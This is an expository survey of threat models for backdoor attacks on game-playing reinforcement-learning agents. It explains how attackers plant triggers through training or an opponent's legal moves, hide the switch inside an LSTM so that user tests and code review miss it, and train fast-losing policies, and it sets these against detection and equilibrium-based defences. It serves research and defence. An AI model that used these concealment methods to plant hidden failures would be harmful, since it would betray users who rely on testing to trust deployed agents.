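# Threat models for backdoor attacks on agents in competitive two-player games

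## Two-player games, trained agents and the parts of a threat model

In this field, an agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions, nearly always using a neural network. In a backdoor attack, an attacker makes the agent play well against ordinary opponents but badly after an opponent makes certain moves. The event that sets off the bad play is called the trigger. An agent with this hidden response is a backdoored agent (some papers say Trojan agent, or victim), and a clean agent is the same kind of agent without it. The developer supplies the agent or part of its training, the user deploys it, and the opponent plays against it. The attacker may be the developer, the opponent, or both.

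A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what the defender can see and do. Researchers have published attacks and defences for two-player games since 2021, but their threat models differ so much that success rates from different papers are often barely comparable. Comparing the threat models requires some vocabulary, a little mathematics and the rules of six games.

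### From stop signs to opponents

Backdoors in neural networks began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read US street signs, but also to classify stop signs with a certain sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as speed limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1%.

Gu and colleagues' threat model has two parties, a user who wants a network and a trainer who provides it. The user may send a network design and training data to the trainer and get weights back, or may download a finished network and adapt it to a new task. Either way, the user tests the result on held-out images the trainer has never seen and rejects it if its accuracy is below a target. A malicious trainer therefore has to provide a network that passes this test but still lets the trainer control what it does when the trigger appears. Even after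 Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, the trigger reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

In the first backdoor attacks on game-playing agents, the attacker altered the agent's input directly, for instance by adding a coloured block to an Atari screen. An opponent can rarely do this. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) give the example in *BACKDOORL* of a driver who can steer into the view of another car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker in financial trading can send orders that show up in someone else's market feed but cannot edit a third party's orders. Wang and colleagues therefore used the opponent's actions as the trigger. Their attack, usually written BackdooRL, is the starting point for most later work on backdoors in competitive games.

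### The game as a mathematical object

The standard model is the two-player Markov game:

$$M = (S, (A_1, A_2), T, (R_1, R_2))$$

$S$ is the set of states, such as all possible positions and velocities of two simulated robots. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of actions available to players 1 and 2. Both players act at every time step, and the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ gives the probability that actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ move the game from state $s$ to state $s'$. The reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ give each player a number, which may depend on the old state, both actions and the new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions.

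A policy $\pi_i$ is the rule player $i$ uses to pick an action from what it observes. If the policy is random, $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ given $s$. Strictly, a player sees an observation rather than the whole state. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), for example, the robots receive their own joint angles, velocities and contact forces and the opponent's relative position and joint angles, but not a complete description of the world. Many papers write $s$ for both the observation and the state.

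Each player tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i^{(t)}$$

where $R_i^{(t)}$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bansal and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 61% of its face value, and one 500 steps away for about 8%.

### Holding one player fixed

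Two learning players are hard to analyse, because each one's best move depends on what the other is turning into. The difficulty goes away if one of them stops learning. Suppose player 2 follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$. Player 1 then faces the transition function

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. The same step absorbs player 2's action into player 1's reward. What remains is a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem that standard learning algorithms handle. In the plain words of *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), the game becomes "a standard RL task". The opponent is now part of the scenery, like the ball in Pong.

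Player 1 needs only black-box access to $\pi_2$ for this to work, meaning that it can play against the fixed agent and watch what happens without seeing inside it. Gleave and colleagues took published agents that nobody had tampered with, held them fixed and trained new opponents against them for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the original agents. In one game, the new opponent won 86% of episodes without ever standing up, while a normal opponent won 47%. An opponent that exploits a weakness no one planted in this way is called an adversarial policy. A sequence of moves that makes an agent collapse is therefore not by itself proof of a backdoor.

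Attackers and defenders both use this reduction. Wang and colleagues hold a normal player fixed and train an agent to lose to it as fast as possible, which produces the bad behaviour they want to hide. For defence, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) holds the suspect agent fixed and trains an opponent whose reward is the suspect's loss. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the attacker's agent fixed while the user's agent learns against it, so the fixed agent's behaviour becomes part of the environment the user's agent adapts to.

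The reduction has two conditions. First, the fixed player must not change. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would not meet this condition. Second, if the fixed player remembers earlier moves, its next action depends on more than the current position, so the formula holds only if $s$ includes the contents of that memory. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, therefore count "trigger seen" or "trigger not seen" as part of the state. This meets the second condition, but a defender who sees the agent only from outside may be unable to observe that part of the state.

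### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. Most of these papers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the agent plays a batch of games and the algorithm then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. PPO clips its objective so that changing an action's probability beyond a set limit in one round brings no extra gain. Bansal and colleagues set this limit at 20% in either direction. Liu and colleagues also test Deep Q-Networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each available action and choose the one with the highest value.

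Imitation learning does not use rewards. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a student network $\pi$ learns to predict an expert's action $a$ from the expert's observation $s$ by minimising the total error $\sum \ell(\pi(s), a)$ over recordings of the expert. Whoever selects the recordings decides what the student learns, including any behaviour that appears in only a fraction of them.

Some policies are recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues say that an LSTM's useful memory fades over time and lasts hundreds of steps at most. This limit matters to an attacker whose trigger ends long before the game is lost. A network without recurrence can use only its current input. In the Atari experiments of Liu and colleagues, that input is the ten most recent frames, so a convolutional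 network (CNN, the standard design for images) cannot react to anything older.

### The test games

Three of the six games come from Bansal and colleagues, who built them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each player is either a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints or a humanoid with 17. Early in training, the agents received small rewards for standing and walking. For most of training, they were rewarded only for the result of the match, playing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The team released both the games and the trained agents, which helps explain why later researchers keep using them.

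The other three are Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, the usual software for training agents on Atari, supported only single-player games until *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020) extended it. Researchers now mostly run the two-player versions through PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent games.

| Game | How a player wins | When the players tie | Rewards |
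|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reaches its own finish line, behind the opponent, first | Neither arrives in time | +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss; −1000 each for a tie |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner crosses the line behind the blocker, or the blocker prevents it | Never | +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss; a successful blocker who has fallen gets 0 |
| Sumo | Knocks the opponent down or pushes it out of the ring | No one wins in time, or a player falls before any contact | +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss; −1000 each for a tie |
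| Pong | Reaches 21 points first, by getting the ball past the opponent | Never | +1 and −1 per point |
| Boxing | Scores a knockout, or leads after two minutes | Level after two minutes | Points scored, minus the opponent's |
| Surround | Reaches ten points first; the opponent gives away a point by hitting a wall or a trail | Never | +1 and −1 per point |

The Atari reward rules are those of PettingZoo's *Pong*, *Boxing* and *Surround*. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) gives the 21-point limit in Pong. In Boxing, a long jab scores one point and a close punch scores two. Retro Replay's *Boxing* entry puts the knockout at 100 landed punches.

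Ties deserve more attention than they usually get. When Wang and colleagues set two normal humanoids against each other, 34.4% of Sumo matches ended in a tie, compared with 1.4% in Run to Goal. Under their Sumo rule, a player who falls before any contact gets a tie. Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that the player left standing wins. A backdoored agent that falls when triggered, before any contact, would therefore tie under Wang and colleagues' rule but lose under Gleave and colleagues' rule.

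Under the original rewards, both players lose 1000 for a tie in Run to Goal or Sumo, so one side's loss is not always the other's gain, although papers often describe the robot games as zero-sum. An opponent trained purely to lower an agent's reward can therefore succeed by standing in the way until time runs out, without ever winning a match. Pong is also not quite zero-sum, because a player who takes more than two seconds to serve loses a point's reward while the opponent gains nothing.

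Papers on the robot games usually report win rates, while Liu and colleagues report average returns for Atari, where the return is close to the winning margin. Their unattacked Pong agent averaged 18.9 out of a possible 21. If an attack halved that figure, the agent would still win by about nine points on average, so a large drop in return need not mean a large drop in win rate.

### The questions a threat model answers

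Researchers organize their threat models differently. Guo and colleagues divide theirs into attacker and defender, while Liu and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker can read and change, both during and after training. Combined, these schemes and those in the other papers reduce to seven questions.

1. What is the attacker's goal? It may be a lost match, a lower return or one particular sequence of actions.
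2. What does the attacker know? The learning algorithm, the network's design and the user's tests all count, and so does the defence. An attack designed by someone who knows the defence it will face is an adaptive attack.
3. What can the attacker read or change during training? Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, grant the attacker complete control over the training process, the data and the rewards. The attacker in Liu and colleagues sees only what an ordinary opponent would see and chooses only that opponent's moves.
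4. What can the attacker read or change during a match? Some attackers alter the agent's observations. Others have to make do with legal moves.
5. What has to stay hidden, and from whom? A user may notice poor results in testing or an odd training record, and a spectator may notice a strange move in a match.
6. What can the defender see? The user in Wang and colleagues can spot a suspicious branch in a program but cannot find a backdoor in a network's weights. The defender in Chen and colleagues never sees the weights, yet can run the agent in a simulator and record its states, actions and rewards.
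7. What resources does the defender have? Chen and colleagues compare defences by whether they need the agent's parameters, clean data (records known to be free of the attack) and retraining. Computing time belongs here too.

Papers do not always give the answers in the paragraph headed "threat model". The defender described by Yu and colleagues receives a finished policy and cannot retrain it, but their detector also needs statistics from clean runs, which someone has to supply.

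The questions can be applied to a hypothetical small trading firm that downloads a trained agent from a public repository and lets it buy and sell on an exchange. A market has more than two participants, but if the other traders' behaviour stays fixed, the reduction above treats them as part of the transition function, leaving the agent and the attacker as the two players. Driving, the other common example, fits a competitive game less well. Gleave and colleagues point out that in collaborative tasks even the best policy may be open to exploitation.

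The attacker wrote and published the agent, and wants it to overpay for a certain share after it sees four small orders at set intervals. The attacker had full control of training and knows the agent thoroughly, but does not know which historical prices the firm will use to test it. During a match, the attacker can place orders but cannot control anyone else's. For the backdoor to stay hidden, the agent must make money in the firm's tests, and the four orders must look like normal trading, because the exchange may be watching even if the firm is not. The firm has the agent's weights and a market simulator, but no clean version of the agent for comparison and no budget for retraining.

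Suppose the firm trains its own agent and downloads only a rival trader for practice. The attacker can no longer tamper with the agent's data, rewards or weights and has to teach the trigger through the rival's trades. The firm now has a full record of the training and can also practise against other rivals. Suppose instead that the developer keeps the agent on its own servers and sells access to it, so the firm sends in market data and gets orders back. The firm then has no weights to inspect or retrain. It can still test sequences of orders in its simulator if the developer allows enough queries, but it will find the trigger only if simulated orders reach the agent's feed much as real ones do.

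## What counts as a backdoor in a game, and what sets it off

Several of the main papers share a two-line definition of a backdoored agent:

$$\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{if not yet triggered} \\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if triggered} \end{cases}$$

A backdoored agent follows $\pi_{\text{win}}$, a competent policy that tries to win, until the trigger appears. It then switches to $\pi_{\text{fail}}$, a policy that tries to lose. Wang and colleagues formulated this for BackdooRL, and Guo and colleagues adopted it in *PolicyCleanse*, as did Chen and colleagues. These papers call it a mixture of two policies, but the trigger determines which policy the agent follows, so the choice is not random.

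The formula describes the policy the attacker wants, but the trained agent only approximates it. To hide the explicit "if", Wang and colleagues train a single network to imitate the two-part policy. In Run to Goal with ants, their agent still won 23.8% of matches after seeing the trigger, compared with 49.9% when it saw none.

The failing half can take several forms. BackdooRL's version tries to lose as fast as possible. Guo and colleagues also built agents that move at random or stand still once triggered, but these lost less reliably, at most 39.4% of the time for ants and 75.9% for humanoids. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. If the trigger ends just before step $i$, the agent performs a fixed list of $g$ actions starting at step $i$, then goes back to playing normally. In their Pong experiments, the list is four steps of doing nothing. A BackdooRL agent is meant to lose the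 match after one trigger, while Liu and colleagues' agent stops playing normally for only $g$ steps, so the opponent has to repeat the trigger to gain more.

### Where the switch is kept

The current state $s$ may not show whether a backdoor has been triggered. Suppose $s$ contains only the positions and velocities of the two humanoids in Run to Goal. In one match, the opponent stands still at the start, which is the trigger. In another, it stumbles and loses the same amount of time. By step 60, $s$ could be identical in both matches, yet the backdoored agent should collapse in the first and run in the second, so something besides the positions and velocities has to record whether the trigger occurred.

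In BackdooRL, the agent's LSTM memory, written $m$ below, holds that record. Wang and colleagues trained the network to imitate recordings of a scripted agent that could read a flag indicating whether the trigger had appeared. They left the flag out of the recordings, so the network had to learn to recognise the trigger from its visible effects. Because the memory fades, the agent has to lose soon after the trigger appears. Their fast-losing policy took about 54 steps on average to lose in the humanoid version of Run to Goal but about 223 in the ant version, where the memory therefore has to last much longer.

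Chen and colleagues instead count the record as part of the game state, so that the policy "remains Markovian". This is mathematically correct if "state" means the pair $(s, m)$, but the difference between $s$ and $(s, m)$ matters a lot to a defender who wants to return to an earlier state and try something else.

That is what Chen and colleagues' defence does. It searches a tree of possible opponent moves, trying one branch, watching the agent, returning to an earlier point and trying another. They argue that any intermediate state can serve as a new starting point for the search. That holds for the pair $(s, m)$, so the defender has to restore both parts. A simulator can restore $s$. What happens to $m$ depends on how the defender runs the agent:

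- A defender who runs the agent locally can copy its memory along with the simulator's state and put both back. The defender does not need to understand the numbers, but this is a little more access than "black-box" usually implies.
- If the agent's memory carries on while the game goes back, a trigger shown on one branch leaves the agent failing on the next, and the defender blames harmless moves.
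- If the defender wipes the memory at each return, the agent forgets any part of the trigger that came before the saved point. With the 25-step triggers that Guo and colleagues use by default and a saved point 15 steps in, the agent sees only the last ten steps, and a working trigger may look harmless.
- The defender can replay the match from its first move every time. This works if all the random numbers repeat too, but it is slow. Testing 1,000 ten-step branches from a point 200 steps into a match takes 210,000 steps instead of 10,000.

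Chen and colleagues built their robot agents with the BackdooRL method, but their published search procedure treats the agent's action as a function of the current state and has no step for saving or restoring the agent's memory. They replay each candidate trigger to confirm that it works, which should rule out harmless moves mistaken for triggers but cannot recover triggers that the search missed. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by running a new episode for each attempt.

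The problem also goes away for an agent without recurrent memory. Liu and colleagues' CNN agents see only the last ten frames, so restoring those frames restores all the information they act on. But this short window also limits how long the attacker's trigger and response can be. If each action takes one frame, a four-step trigger stays in view throughout a four-step response. With eight steps of each, most of the trigger would be out of view before the response ended.

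### Ways of delivering a trigger

The most direct way to deliver a trigger is to alter the agent's observation without changing the game itself, as the early Atari attacks did. The attacker can choose the exact input but needs access to the agent's camera or data feed during the match. Someone with that much control often wouldn't need a backdoor. In Pong, for example, they could erase the ball from the agent's view. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize attacks that assume deep access to the victim.

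An attacker can also arrange the agent's surroundings without falsifying its sensor readings. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind BackdooRL, did this with traffic in *Stop-and-Go*. When people drive around a circular track, small variations in speed can grow into waves of braking and accelerating. A single well-controlled autonomous car can smooth out these waves, and the attack targets the neural network that controls such a car. The network takes the vehicles' positions and speeds as input and outputs the car's acceleration and lane changes.

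The trigger is a particular combination of speeds and positions. After it appears, the car either brakes and accelerates to bring the waves back, or drives into the vehicle in front, which the team calls an insurance attack. The attackers chose combinations that are physically possible and hard to tell apart from genuine traffic data. In normal driving, the backdoor reduced the controller's total reward by at most 1%.

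A malicious driver can help create the right combination, but only "to an extent", according to *Stop-and-Go*, because the driver controls one car and the trigger may depend on several. Other drivers can spoil the combination or, in principle, produce it by accident. *BackdooRL* treats this attack as a limited form of observation tampering, on the grounds that the traffic controller does not interact with the other vehicles. That seems wrong, since the controller drives a car among them and changes how they move. However, the traffic setting has no opponent trying to beat the controller.

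In a competitive game, the attacker can deliver the trigger by playing as the opponent, because the opponent's actions affect the states the agent must observe to play. The trigger in BackdooRL is the opponent standing still for a while, and in Liu and colleagues' Atari experiments it is the opponent doing nothing for four steps. During the match, the attacker needs only the access that every opponent has, which the user cannot remove without cancelling the match.

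| Delivery | What the attacker changes | Access needed during the match | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing on the observation | The agent's input, but not the game | A way into its sensors or data feed | Getting that access |
| Arranging the surroundings | Nearby objects, such as the speed of a car | Presence near the agent | Others can spoil the trigger or set it off by chance |
| Making legal moves | Only the attacker's own actions | A place as the opponent | The moves must be possible and visible to the agent, and may cost time |

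Some cases fall between these rows. Chen and colleagues also test a controller for a mobile phone network, in which an attacking handset sends a crafted series of signal measurements. The handset writes part of the controller's input, but only the part a handset is supposed to supply.

An attacker can perform a legal trigger with little effect on its own score. Liu and colleagues had their attacker perform trigger moves against a normal opponent in Surround, where the best possible score is 10. They say that its average return fell as it spent more time on the trigger, but their table shows a slight rise, from 9.63 with no triggers to 9.72 with triggers taking up 30% of the time. The difference is tiny either way. A trigger that requires standing still in a race or a fight could hurt the attacker's score more.

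### Who plants it and who uses it

BackdooRL has two parties, a user and a malicious developer. The developer trains the agent and later plays against it, so the same person plants and uses the trigger. A user who knew this could stay safe by refusing to play against anything the developer controls.

Liu and colleagues separate the person who plants the backdoor from the one who triggers it. Their developer supplies a practice opponent that teaches the agent the trigger during training. After that, any opponent who knows the trigger can activate it and can rely on an add-on network to decide when. Because the developer never has to play a match, refusing to play the developer's agents would no longer protect the user, and the user could infer little from a suspicious defeat about who planted the backdoor. The trigger is also easy to pass on because it can be as simple as "do nothing for four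 steps."

A third person might find and use a trigger without being told about it. Chen and colleagues found working triggers for their backdoored ants in 58.6% of search runs by making random moves. A rival who finds a trigger this way has no connection to the developer and may not know that the agent's weakness is a backdoor.

### Weaknesses nobody planted

Like an attacker with an adversarial policy, that rival holds the agent fixed and looks for play that beats it. *PATROL* (Wenbo Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a game company that releases an agent for people to play against. The attacker can see the agent's observations, actions and rewards but cannot read its network, tamper with the game or influence the agent's training. An attacker who plants a backdoor can influence training, but during the match both attackers can have exactly the same access.

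Gleave and colleagues rewarded their opponent only for beating the agent. The *PATROL* paper describes a later method that adds a second reward, which grows with the difference between what the agent does when facing the opponent and what it would do otherwise. This method won more often in You Shall Not Pass and in a simulated robot version of Pong. Opponents of this kind struggle in Sumo with ants, where the agent is so stable that they have few ways to disturb it.

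Adversarial policies also work against agents much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, at superhuman settings. These opponents were poor Go players overall. The most effective one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo responded to the threat. People could learn this strategy and win without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

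In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness: training KataGo on hand-made positions of this type, repeatedly attacking and retraining it, and switching to a different network design. The defences helped against known attacks, but new opponents trained against each defended program still won most of their games.

KataGo has a weakness that nobody planted, though a user who knew only the symptoms might well suspect a backdoor. The program plays superbly until its opponent builds a certain pattern, and then it makes mistakes that lose the game. A person who knows the pattern can exploit it at will.

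### Two hard cases

The two-line formula is not enough to determine whether a weakness is a backdoor. Guo and colleagues report in *PolicyCleanse* that their backdoored Sumo humanoids often fall when the opponent does something unusual. Even moves from their search program before it had learned anything could make the humanoids fall. They suspect that the agent had overfitted to the normal opponent's moves, so it reacted to any other moves as if they were a trigger.

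The formula fits this agent if "triggered" means "the opponent has done something unfamiliar". It also fits a clean agent that learned to walk against a narrow range of opponents and falls over whenever it meets a new one. The two agents could behave identically, but they differ in their history, because an attacker deliberately taught the first one to fail.

It therefore seems best to reserve "backdoor" for a weakness that someone caused on purpose by influencing how the agent was made. The Sumo humanoid has a backdoor under this definition, though far more than the trigger its maker chose now sets it off. That also makes a trigger easy to find, so a defence that finds one in this agent may still miss a narrow one in another.

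The other hard case is a weakness that the developer noticed and left in. A company might train an agent honestly, discover during testing that it collapses when its opponent lies down, and sell it anyway. An employee might then tell a friend who will be playing against the agent. Nobody tampered with the training, so this is not a backdoor in the sense above, and an inspector would find nothing wrong in the training records. During a match, though, the user is in the same position as the victim of a backdoor, because the opponent knows how to exploit the weakness. A defender who tests the agent by playing against it has the same chance of finding the weakness whether or not someone planted it.

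Now suppose the company trained twenty agents from different random starts, without tampering with any of the runs, and sold the one with the most useful weakness. This should count as planting the weakness, because the company deliberately chose an agent that had it. It would also be very hard to prove, since the record of the chosen run looks normal and the evidence is in the nineteen agents that the company threw away.

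### Evidence that someone planted a weakness

If a tester finds a ten-move sequence after which an agent falls over, the best evidence that someone planted this behaviour would be training records that show recordings in which the agent loses on purpose, altered rewards, or a practice opponent that keeps giving away points after the same sequence. Testers who have only downloaded the finished agent will rarely have such records, so they have to argue from its behaviour.

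One way to tell a backdoor from a natural weakness is to run the same search on clean agents. If the search finds triggers only in backdoored agents, ordinary training probably doesn't produce the weakness. Guo and colleagues searched 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of body, and found no triggers in the clean ones. They also plotted the moves, and most of the triggers they found lay close to the true triggers and far from normal play. They argue from these two results that the triggers they found are not natural.

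The backdoored and clean agents differ in more than the backdoor, which weakens the comparison. All the backdoored agents are LSTMs, while the clean ones are LSTMs only in Sumo and simpler networks without memory in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass. The clean agents also learned by reinforcement learning, and the backdoored ones by imitation. Either difference could make an agent easier to disrupt. In Sumo, where the network types match, the backdoored agent falls over at almost anything unusual. A better control would be an LSTM trained to imitate the same winning policy from recordings without triggers.

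The search also covers only a small part of what an opponent can do. The searching opponent makes 10 moves against a humanoid, or 40 against an ant, and then does nothing for 50 steps while the tester watches. Gleave and colleagues' opponents acted throughout the match and beat clean agents in some of these games. This does not contradict Guo and colleagues' result, which rules out only those weaknesses in their clean agents that a brief burst of moves can set off and that their search can find.

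Another possible test is whether the agent keeps failing after the strange moves stop. A planted trigger is supposed to be short and have a lasting effect, while an adversarial policy may have to keep up its odd behaviour. For a fair test, the opponent should return to normal play. Guo and colleagues instead have it stand still, which is BackdooRL's usual trigger. Falls also complicate the test, because a humanoid on the ground stays in trouble whatever its memory contains. An ant that walks normally again a few seconds later would be more informative.

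Chen and colleagues measured how closely the triggers they found match the planted ones. For each game, they compared one true trigger with 100 found triggers and 100 sequences from a clean agent, adding up the absolute differences between the moves. For humanoids, the average distance from the true trigger was 8.9 for the found triggers and 12.7 for the clean sequences. For ants, it was 4.5 and 5.6. The found triggers were therefore about 30% closer for humanoids and about 20% closer for ants, which supports the view that the search is picking up the planted response, more convincingly for humanoids than for ants. Guo and colleagues also found ants the harder case, with the true trigger on the boundary between normal moves and the triggers they found.

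Only a researcher who planted the backdoor can make this comparison, however, because a user does not have the true trigger. A user might have a second agent from an unrelated developer. If both agents fail in the same way, a common flaw in the training methods is more likely than two separately planted backdoors. The Go weakness looks like a common flaw of this kind. If only one agent fails, a planted backdoor becomes more plausible, but two agents without backdoors can also have different weaknesses.

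None of these tests can establish intent from behaviour alone, but they can provide evidence for or against deliberate planting. That may be enough for many users. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent mainly needs to know that ten moves can make it fall over, although they would need to know why if they were deciding whether to sue the developer.

### A guaranteed floor for users who train their own agent

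PATROL takes a different approach and tries to limit the damage from every possible opponent at once. It relies on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Write $V^1(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for player 1's expected return when the players use policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. In a zero-sum game, player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, so an equilibrium pair $(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*)$ satisfies

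$$V^1(\pi^1, \pi^2_*) \;\le\; V^1(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*) \;\le\; V^1(\pi^1_*, \pi^2)$$

for every $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. The right-hand side gives the protection. If player 1 keeps to $\pi^1_*$, no opponent can push its return below the middle value, which is therefore a floor.

In matching pennies, one of the test games in *PATROL*, each player picks heads or tails. Player 1 gets a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If player 1 picks heads 70% of the time and the opponent always picks tails, the coins match only 30% of the time, and player 1 loses 0.4 points per round on average. If player 1 picks each side half the time, it averages zero against any opponent, even one who knows its strategy.

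For larger games, Guo and colleagues keep several candidate policies for each player, two per side in their experiments. In each round, every candidate trains with PPO against the strongest current candidate on the other side, and a second network estimates how well each pair will do. This is meant to close the gap between the best result player 1 can secure and the lowest result player 2 can force on it, which are equal at an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues prove that the method approaches an equilibrium to within an error that depends on the accuracy of the estimates and shrinks with more games.

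In seven small games with known solutions, PATROL reached the equilibrium every time, while the standard training methods often did not. Nobody knows the equilibrium in the robot games and StarCraft II, so the researchers could not check for it directly and attacked the trained agents instead. On average, neither type of adversarial policy did better against a PATROL agent than that agent's training opponent did. This is good evidence of robustness to those attacks, but weaker evidence of a guaranteed minimum performance, since some stronger opponent may exist that neither attack found.

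Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's performance, but that bound can also be low, and it doesn't guarantee any particular win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, one of their two agents won only 24% of matches against its own partner. The proof also requires a zero-sum game, which Sumo is not under its original rewards, and simultaneous moves, so it gives no guarantee for Go.

Guo and colleagues exclude Trojan attacks from their study because the attacker they consider has no access to training, but the mathematics also applies to backdoors. An opponent who knows a trigger is one more possible $\pi^2$. If the trigger could push the agent's return below the floor, the inequality would be false and the agent would not be at an equilibrium. Training an agent to a true equilibrium, with a trustworthy simulator and software, therefore protects the user from triggers as well as from natural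 weaknesses.

A user who downloads an agent gets no such protection. The developer may say that the agent came from PATROL, but the user can't confirm this from the weights. To check the floor, the user would have to find the strongest possible opponent, which is hard for the same reason that triggers are hard to find. Each opponent the user tries puts an upper limit on the floor, but failing to find a stronger opponent, however many times, doesn't prove that the floor is that high.

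Some users are in between, because they train their own agent but download a rival for it to practise against. In PATROL, the user trains the policies on both sides, so an outsider supplies neither. Downloading the rival lets an outsider supply one of them, which is all the access Liu and colleagues' attacker needs.

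## An attacker who trains the whole agent

In BackdooRL, Wang and colleagues assume that a malicious developer has complete control over the agent's training, including the data, the rewards, the learning algorithm and the network design. The user either hires the developer to train the agent or downloads a policy that the developer has already trained. Once the user has the agent, the developer can influence it only by playing against it.

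The user can read the program that comes with the policy and would notice a suspicious structure in it, but cannot find a backdoor hidden in the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues require the agent to behave normally against normal opponents, which amounts to assuming that the user will try the agent in ordinary matches. They set no specific test that the agent has to pass, whereas Gu and colleagues used held-out images for this in *BadNets*.

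A user who hires a developer to train an agent can specify the network, as the user in *BadNets* could, but a user who downloads a finished policy cannot. *BackdooRL* treats the two cases alike. If a user who hired a developer insisted on a network without memory, BackdooRL's design would no longer work as described, because the agent could not remember a trigger that had already ended. An LSTM would not look odd to a user downloading a policy, since some honest agents for these games are LSTMs too.

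### One network with a memory

The simplest backdoored agent would be a program that switches between two policies. Wang and colleagues build this program first, and it does what the attacker wants. But anyone reading the code would see the switch and the true-or-false variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The researchers therefore train a single network to imitate the program, and the network's LSTM memory replaces the variable.

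This step is necessary only if the user can read the program. Chen and colleagues note that some suppliers give customers only an interface for sending observations and getting actions back. A developer who sold access this way could run the two-policy program on their own servers. That attack would take less work than BackdooRL and would probably be more reliable, since an imitating network makes mistakes that the program does not.

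The agent needs memory because of a different assumption, that a long trigger would attract attention. The developer wants to show the trigger for as few steps as possible and then play normally. A short trigger also helps in a race, because an opponent that stands still for the whole match never reaches the finish line. The agent therefore has to keep failing after the trigger ends, which requires an LSTM. The LSTM's memory fades over a few hundred steps at most, so the agent may start playing well again if the match lasts longer.

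How long the agent must remember the trigger depends partly on its body. A humanoid needs to remember the trigger only until it falls over, because the fall puts it at a disadvantage even if it then forgets. An ant has four legs and is much harder to topple, so it may have to keep losing deliberately until its opponent crosses the line.

### Learning to lose quickly

An obvious way to lose is to do nothing. In Run to Goal with ants, however, a motionless ant blocks the opponent's path, and the opponent needs many steps to get round it. A better loser would step aside first and then stop. Designing such behaviour by hand takes time and a good knowledge of each game, so Wang and colleagues let reinforcement learning find it. They hold the opponent fixed and use PPO to train an agent that maximises

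$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(c - R_1^{(t)}\right), \qquad c < 0$$

$R_1^{(t)}$ is the agent's ordinary reward at step $t$. The minus sign turns every loss into a gain. The constant $c$ is a small penalty for each step the match continues, so the agent does best by losing early.

A simplified example shows how much discounting and the per-step penalty each contribute. Suppose the agent's ordinary reward is zero until the match ends and −1000 when it loses, and $\gamma$ is 0.995, the value Bansal and colleagues used. With no per-step penalty, losing at step 54 is worth about 763 points and losing at step 110 about 576, so discounting alone favours the earlier loss by 187 points. If $c = -1$, the values drop to about 715 and 491, and the gap grows to 224.

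The per-step penalty matters more in games that also give rewards during play. Suppose an agent could lose two points of ordinary reward at every step by stumbling. Under the reversed objective with $c = -1$, each such step would be worth $-1 - (-2) = +1$, and the agent might prefer to stumble for as long as possible. The attacker would then need a penalty of more than two points per step to make delay unattractive.

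The objective also has no separate term for losing the match. In Run to Goal and Sumo, a tie carries the same penalty as a loss, so this agent gains nothing by losing instead of tying. In Sumo, it therefore gains nothing by waiting for contact before it falls.

Wang and colleagues trained the failing agents until their performance levelled off, typically after 40 to 60 rounds. They then counted how many steps each took to fail against a normal opponent, and did the same for an agent that took no action.

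| Game | Trained to fail | Doing nothing | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 223.5 | 265.8 | 16% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 53.6 | 109.9 | 51% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 63.0 | 71.7 | 12% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 40.2 | 60.9 | 34% |

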